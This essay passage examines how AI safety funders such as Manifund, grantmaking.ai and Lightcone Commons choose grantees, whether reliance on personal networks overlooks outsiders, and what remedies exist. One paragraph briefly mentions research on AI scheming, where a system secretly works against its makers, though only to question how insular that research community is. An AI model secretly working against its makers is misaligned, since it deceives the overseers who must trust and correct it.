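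The platform tested this in the summer of 2026 with a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applications were mostly public, and anyone could comment on them or endorse them (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). The organisers set aside $100,000 to give the best commenters budgets of their own, so a stranger could in principle become a regrantor by writing good reviews. Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech reviewed the applications and made the decisions. All three were already Manifund regrantors (Manifund, *Find funding fast*), so the round did more to widen who could comment than who could decide.

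The first round attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, fewer than 6% of those who applied. The grants averaged about $30,000, and recipients promised to publish progress reports every quarter. Those reports should eventually help show whether the endorsements were sound, though a fair test would also have to follow some unsuccessful applicants. The organisers had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by November they had not announced a second.

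### Following an evaluator at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, lets donors keep their money until they have seen what the evaluators recommend. Each evaluator ranks projects and sets how much money a project should get before the next one becomes a better use of funds. Donors can rank projects the same way, or rank the evaluators and give according to those evaluators' choices.

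When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant.

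Habryka suggests that a donor who knows none of the evaluators spend about ten hours judging them by reading their assessments and watching their debates, compared with about 50 hours for a donor who wants to judge applications directly. By November the platform had 15 confirmed evaluators, including Habryka, Parikh, Lundin and Stein-Perlman, and its first round was expected to distribute about $45 million. The funders have since settled that round's grants. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except for any that a donor brings.

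Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, so one who directs $1 million earns $20,000. This fee pays for work that Manifund's regrantors at first did unpaid. It also rewards evaluators for attracting donors, who may trust an assessment because it is persuasive, long before anyone knows how the grants turned out.

Grant evaluators can have very little time for each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a recent SFF round that he helped evaluate, which had more than 200 applications. SFF asks its evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, and he felt short of time even though he spent longer. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their areas, which gives them more time for each one they read but leaves some projects depending on very few readers.

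### Recommending in public

Unlike a private reference, what a regrantor writes on Manifund remains available after the funding decision. A donor can look up what a regrantor wrote three years ago, see what became of the project, and give that regrantor more or less money. Becker found that the prospect of looking foolish in front of his peers made him question his reasoning more than he had when making ordinary donations.

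Other funders can use the information too. Leech asked Manifund's regrantors to support an overview of AI safety research, and two of them gave $9,000. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then saw the proposal in a public post and added $5,000.

But a donor who reads the record will mostly find praise, because regrantors explain the grants they make and rarely the ones they decline. Donors worried about adverse selection need to hear from the people who said no. Some regrantors, including Becker, criticise in public, but a researcher may hesitate to write that a colleague's project is weak when that colleague could be reviewing their own proposal next year. The new platforms let reviewers share such criticism privately. Grantmaking.ai offers donors access to reviewers' private comments. On Lightcone Commons, applicants do not see evaluators' assessments, and evaluators can restrict who else reads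 them.

Applicants take a risk as well. When Manifund launched its programme, one commenter pointed out that a public application is riskier for someone with an unusual name, because an employer can easily find it years later.

Copying is easier to reduce. A reader of the grantmaking.ai announcement suggested collecting people's opinions privately first, then letting them read the discussion and recording how their opinions changed. Readers would still get a public record, and could tell whether a second opinion was formed independently or copied from the first. Brooks replied that his team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided not to for that round.

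## Applicants nobody can vouch for: what is lost and what can be done

A public record of endorsements helps donors decide which reviewers to trust, but it doesn't help applicants no reviewer has heard of. People who object to funding through personal connections tend to make three complaints together: funders miss good outsiders, grantmakers favour their friends, and a field funded this way gets too little criticism. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a grantmaker who never favours friends might still reject every stranger because she has nobody to ask about them.

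### Good people whom the funders don't know

*Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a 2022 EA Forum post, accepts that grantmakers need shortcuts, such as asking whether anyone in their network can vouch for an applicant, but raises the concern that they all use the same ones. If two virus scanners each catch 90% of viruses but miss the same 10%, the second is useless. If their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 99% between them. Grantmakers who live in the same cities and know the same people are more like the scanners that miss the same viruses.

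Some commenters defended the shortcuts. One compared grantmaking with hiring, where nobody would hire someone from a LinkedIn profile. The commenter argued that the hardest decisions depend on private information, which a few close colleagues can share more easily than a hundred can. Strangers also take more work to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants to his new team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it is "just so much easier" if he already knows the person.

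A second post from 2022, *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, asks how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants. Its writer was least sure of this part of the argument because they had no data from other fields. A commenter with experience of other funders thought that most big philanthropy relies on contacts more than effective altruism does. The commenter added that academic funders rely less on contacts but want credentials from elite institutions, which shuts out different people. In effective altruism, by contrast, posting something useful on the Forum was often enough to get a funder's attention.

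When the Long-Term Future Fund published its August 2019 grants, a reader noticed that nearly all the independent AI safety researchers it had funded that year had little or no online presence. The reader would have chosen people who wrote good posts and comments on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and named five such people. One of them replied that the fund had turned him down the round before. He had not put much effort into that application, and he had no referees because he didn't know many people in the research community. He suspected that people who post online are a little more isolated than most, since anyone with colleagues can get feedback from them.

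Habryka answered that he was usually excited when an active online contributor applied, but that few did. Some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking, and Habryka agreed that this selected for slightly different things. Another commenter thought people met at private research retreats were better on average than those who posted online. The reader had not been invited to some of these events and found others too expensive.

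Habryka had a point, since a fund can't pay people who don't apply. But somebody with no referees may reasonably guess that applying is hopeless. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Danielle Li, an economist who has studied grant reviewers, tells Love that researchers who expect bias against them will put less into their applications or their research. The reader's public evidence was also fairly good. One of the five names was Evan Hubinger, who led the funding of Timaeus four years later.

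A pseudonymous product designer described a year of rejections in *The Cost of a Closed Loop* (2026). One organisation working on AI and animal welfare turned her down three times in nine months, featured a product she had built in its fundraising material, and then asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer. She wrote that people with similar backgrounds, who had started when she did, became mentors on programmes that would not admit her. She blamed a habit of choosing people through referrals. Her account is one-sided, and nobody can check it because she does not name the organisations. It is mostly about courses, fellowships and jobs rather than grants. Still, a funder that had rejected her would have had no reason to notice the loss, because she took her work elsewhere and won an award there.

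Funders sometimes admit that they miss promising applicants. The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which funds projects in many fields. He wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that he had received 654 applications and funded 42. He said that many of the others had great ideas, and that his team turned some of them down because it could not look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

### What a success rate leaves out

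The invented example of 100 applicants shows why a funder might never discover this. Twenty were good, and a trusted independent referee praised 14 of them along with 16 of the other 80. Suppose the referee knows only half the applicants in each group, and the fund rejects everyone else.

| | Referee knows everyone | Referee knows half |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants funded | 14 | 7 |
| Other applicants funded | 16 | 8 |
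| Share of grants that go to good applicants | 47% | 47% |
| Good applicants missed | 6 | 13 |

The fund now misses more than twice as many good people, but its success rate is the same. Even a careful review of all 15 grants would find nothing wrong. A fund's report that its grants turned out well is therefore evidence about the people it chose, and a critic who wants to know about the others has to look at the rejections.

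Defenders of networks would probably object that good applicants are more likely to be known. Suppose the referee knows 15 of the 20 good applicants and 35 of the other 80. The success rate then rises to 60% on average, so being known is useful evidence, but the fund still misses nine or ten good applicants.

Missing good applicants whom nobody can vouch for may not matter much if the fund can only afford 15 grants. A longer list would then help only if the fund could tell which of the good applicants were best. But EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund because it expects far more money to arrive than existing organisations can use. If that is right, overlooking good applicants is becoming a bigger loss.

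### Grants to friends

Some critics think the problem is partiality. In 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group that had run out of money published a complaint about the funders that had turned it down. He said the large AI safety funders judged most policy applications informally, without written scoring criteria, and that grantmakers' warm relations with researchers could subtly bias them towards research. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored applications against published criteria.

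One Long-Term Future Fund manager told the critic that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. The critic disproved this with examples from other foundations. A grantmaker elsewhere replied more convincingly that advocates scored on how many meetings they had with Congress would schedule pointless ones. The critic had an obvious stake in the matter, but he made a good narrower point, that a grantmaker who has to score a friend's proposal against written criteria must either be fair or knowingly write down something false. Written criteria work best when there is something to count, such as beds in a shelter, and a grantmaker scoring "research promise" could still easily favor a friend.

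Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. But a pattern of grants to friends doesn't prove favouritism. When someone complained that Open Philanthropy's big alignment grants went to groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, a reader who had spent time in Berkeley replied that people who care about AI safety move there to be near each other, then work in the same offices and go to the same parties as the grantmakers.

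The issue came up again in August 2026, when the managers of the LTFF decided to send much of its remaining money through Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of EA Funds' announcement thought the fees were a smaller problem than the fact that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving out the money. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

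The best evidence on how much harm partiality does comes from medicine. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score applications. According to an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), she matched almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

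Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would not have separated quality from favour. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She measured quality by counting later citations to the proposed work. She could do this even for proposals the NIH rejected, because applicants had often nearly finished the research when they applied and published it anyway.

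Reviewers were both biased and better informed. In the draft, each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 3%, the same effect as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when the work was close to their own. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that removing close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The published paper concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

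This weakly supports Habryka's reluctance to send the one knowledgeable manager out of the room. Li measured closeness of subject using citations, and a reviewer may cite someone she has never met. A housemate could be as biased as a close colleague without having the expertise. Li's applicants were also mostly established scientists with preliminary results, so committees had much more to read than a fund has about a first-time applicant. The result may not hold everywhere, since closer reviewers were harsher in the blinded experiment that Gallo and colleagues cite. Hiding applicants' names may explain some of that difference, but the two studies also measured closeness differently.

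Li thought the bias could be harmful. She told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks clubby. Her 3% figure doesn't include such people, because they never applied.

### Too little criticism

A closed network could also lower the quality of research. According to *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, people find it harder to notice mistakes in the views of someone they like, and harder still to point them out. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, and suggests that this lets a few ideas dominate. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which Dan Hendrycks has called "misguided" and attributed to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complain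 that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore the usual journals and conferences.

Transformer also quotes researchers worried about the study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its makers. They argue that most papers reporting such behaviour come from a small, tight-knit group of authors who already expect dangerous AI and may read too much into ambiguous results. They compare these authors to the scientists who, fifty years ago, convinced themselves that apes were learning language.

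None of this isolates the effect of grants. Interpretability might have become popular because it looked promising, and conventional academic fields have fashions too. Ordinary peer review isn't currently much of an alternative either, because overworked machine learning reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT and even the fastest conferences take about three months. LessWrong often provides quicker and more detailed comments. Some of the critics are also insiders. Hendrycks has had one of Manifund's larger budgets, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. People with secure positions can evidently criticise the field and keep their funding. It is much less clear whether people hoping for a first grant feel as free to criticise it, and nobody has surveyed them.

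### What funders can do instead

The obvious remedy is to use more judges, as Manifund does. But this also gives harmful projects more chances of finding a backer, so one commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* preferred to keep the number of judges steady and recruit them from different countries and academic backgrounds. Becker's review of his own regrants suggests that a fresh perspective matters more than a large network of contacts.

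Funders can also stop requiring an early supporter. SFF guarantees consideration only to applications that have already won a "speculation grant", a quick preliminary award. Over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. When he launched Lightcone Commons, Habryka said he intended to drop that requirement there.

Other remedies give the funder some evidence about a person nobody knows.

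| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a work sample | An hour or two of a specialist's time | People with demanding jobs may have nothing to show | BlueDot |
| Paid trial task | A fee, plus time to set and mark the task | A good week doesn't guarantee six good months | BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and EA Funds don't advertise one |
| Small first grant | Often a few thousand dollars | Many will lead nowhere | BlueDot, Manifund's regrantors |
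| Same set questions for every referee | A form or short call each | Referees whom applicants choose are still kind | None of the three advertises this |
| Audit of rejections | A few hours per case, a year or more later | Some people gave up because they were rejected | Li did something similar for the NIH |

Work samples seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. In the invented example, suppose a specialist reads work by the 50 applicants the referee doesn't know, and approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. She finds six more good applicants and wrongly approves eight others. The fund now makes 29 grants, of which 13 (45%) go to good people. That is almost the same success rate as before, with nearly twice as many good people funded. But if each applicant's work takes two hours to read, she would need 100 hours, which is a lot to ask of a busy researcher.

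BlueDot limits this burden by assessing applications in stages. It first asks for links to applicants' strongest work. It asks a follow-up question, consults an expert or contacts a reference only if the application is promising and the answer could change the decision. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also used stages in an open call for alignment research. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. That process suits people with an institution behind them better than people working alone.

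Small grants let the funder see what a stranger does with money. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000, usually decides in about five days, and has made 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million, or roughly $3,200 each. One grant can lead to another. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received a grant from Coefficient Giving's programme in early 2020 to spend a year learning AI governance, and a second in late 2021 towards a PhD at Cambridge. Small grants don't remove the advantage of being known, though. BlueDot's first 77 went mostly to its own course participants and facilitators, according to *We’ve given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot still says that these people and active members of the field are more likely to receive one.

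Asking every referee the same questions would mainly help applicants whose supervisors work in other fields. A physics professor who has never heard of the grantmaker can still describe what she saw the applicant do. However, standard questions would not make generous referees any stricter.

Only an audit can show a fund which good applicants it missed. Each year, a fund could draw 20 rejected applications at random and look up what the people did next. At three hours each, this would take 60 hours, about as long as the LTFF spent on five grants. The fund would need to interpret the results carefully, since someone who achieved nothing after a rejection may only have lacked the money. Funding a few of the rejected applicants would be a clearer test. If the fund in the example gave $3,000 each to ten of the 50 unknown applicants, chosen by lot, it would spend $30,000 and find two good ones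 on average, with about a one in twelve chance of finding none. Some scientists would go further and distribute research money by lottery once reviewers have removed the clearly deficient proposals.

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that will assess its grants' impact and explain why it funded some of the projects. The plan does not mention following up on rejected applicants.

### What an applicant without contacts can do

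Applicants without references can help themselves most by finishing something that a stranger can check quickly, such as a replication of a published safety result with the code attached. It needn't be expensive. Most of BlueDot's early rapid grants paid for computing, typically a few hundred dollars, so that people could test models or repeat other researchers' experiments. A clear account of why an experiment failed is also worth including because it shows how the applicant thinks.

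A former boss or supervisor from another field who watched the applicant work is a better reference than a well-known researcher who met them once. The applicant can ask that person to describe specific events and make comparisons, and can separately suggest a specialist who can judge the work without knowing its author. Funders also worry about whether strangers share their aims. In the comments on *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, its writer pointed out that acquaintance is only a stand-in for shared values, and that people can show directly that they care about the mission. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot both let applicants do this by asking how their plans would help reduce catastrophic risks.

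Courses are another way into AI safety. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course. Coefficient Giving then paid for her master's degree and a summer of preparation, and she now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Someone ready to work full-time on moving into AI safety can apply for one of BlueDot's career transition grants, which run from $20,000 to $200,000. Earlier in 2026 BlueDot described these grants as being for people already in its network, but it no longer requires a previous connection. It wants evidence of recent work and accepts strong work from another field. Grantees send weekly updates, have regular check-ins, and may get introductions to people who can give feedback or offer opportunities. By the end of the grant, someone who began with no referees should have at least one who has watched them work for months.

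BlueDot had made 84 of these grants by November, so the competition is probably stiff. It cannot send money to a long list of countries, including India, China, Iran and Russia, but Coefficient Giving accepts applications from any country.
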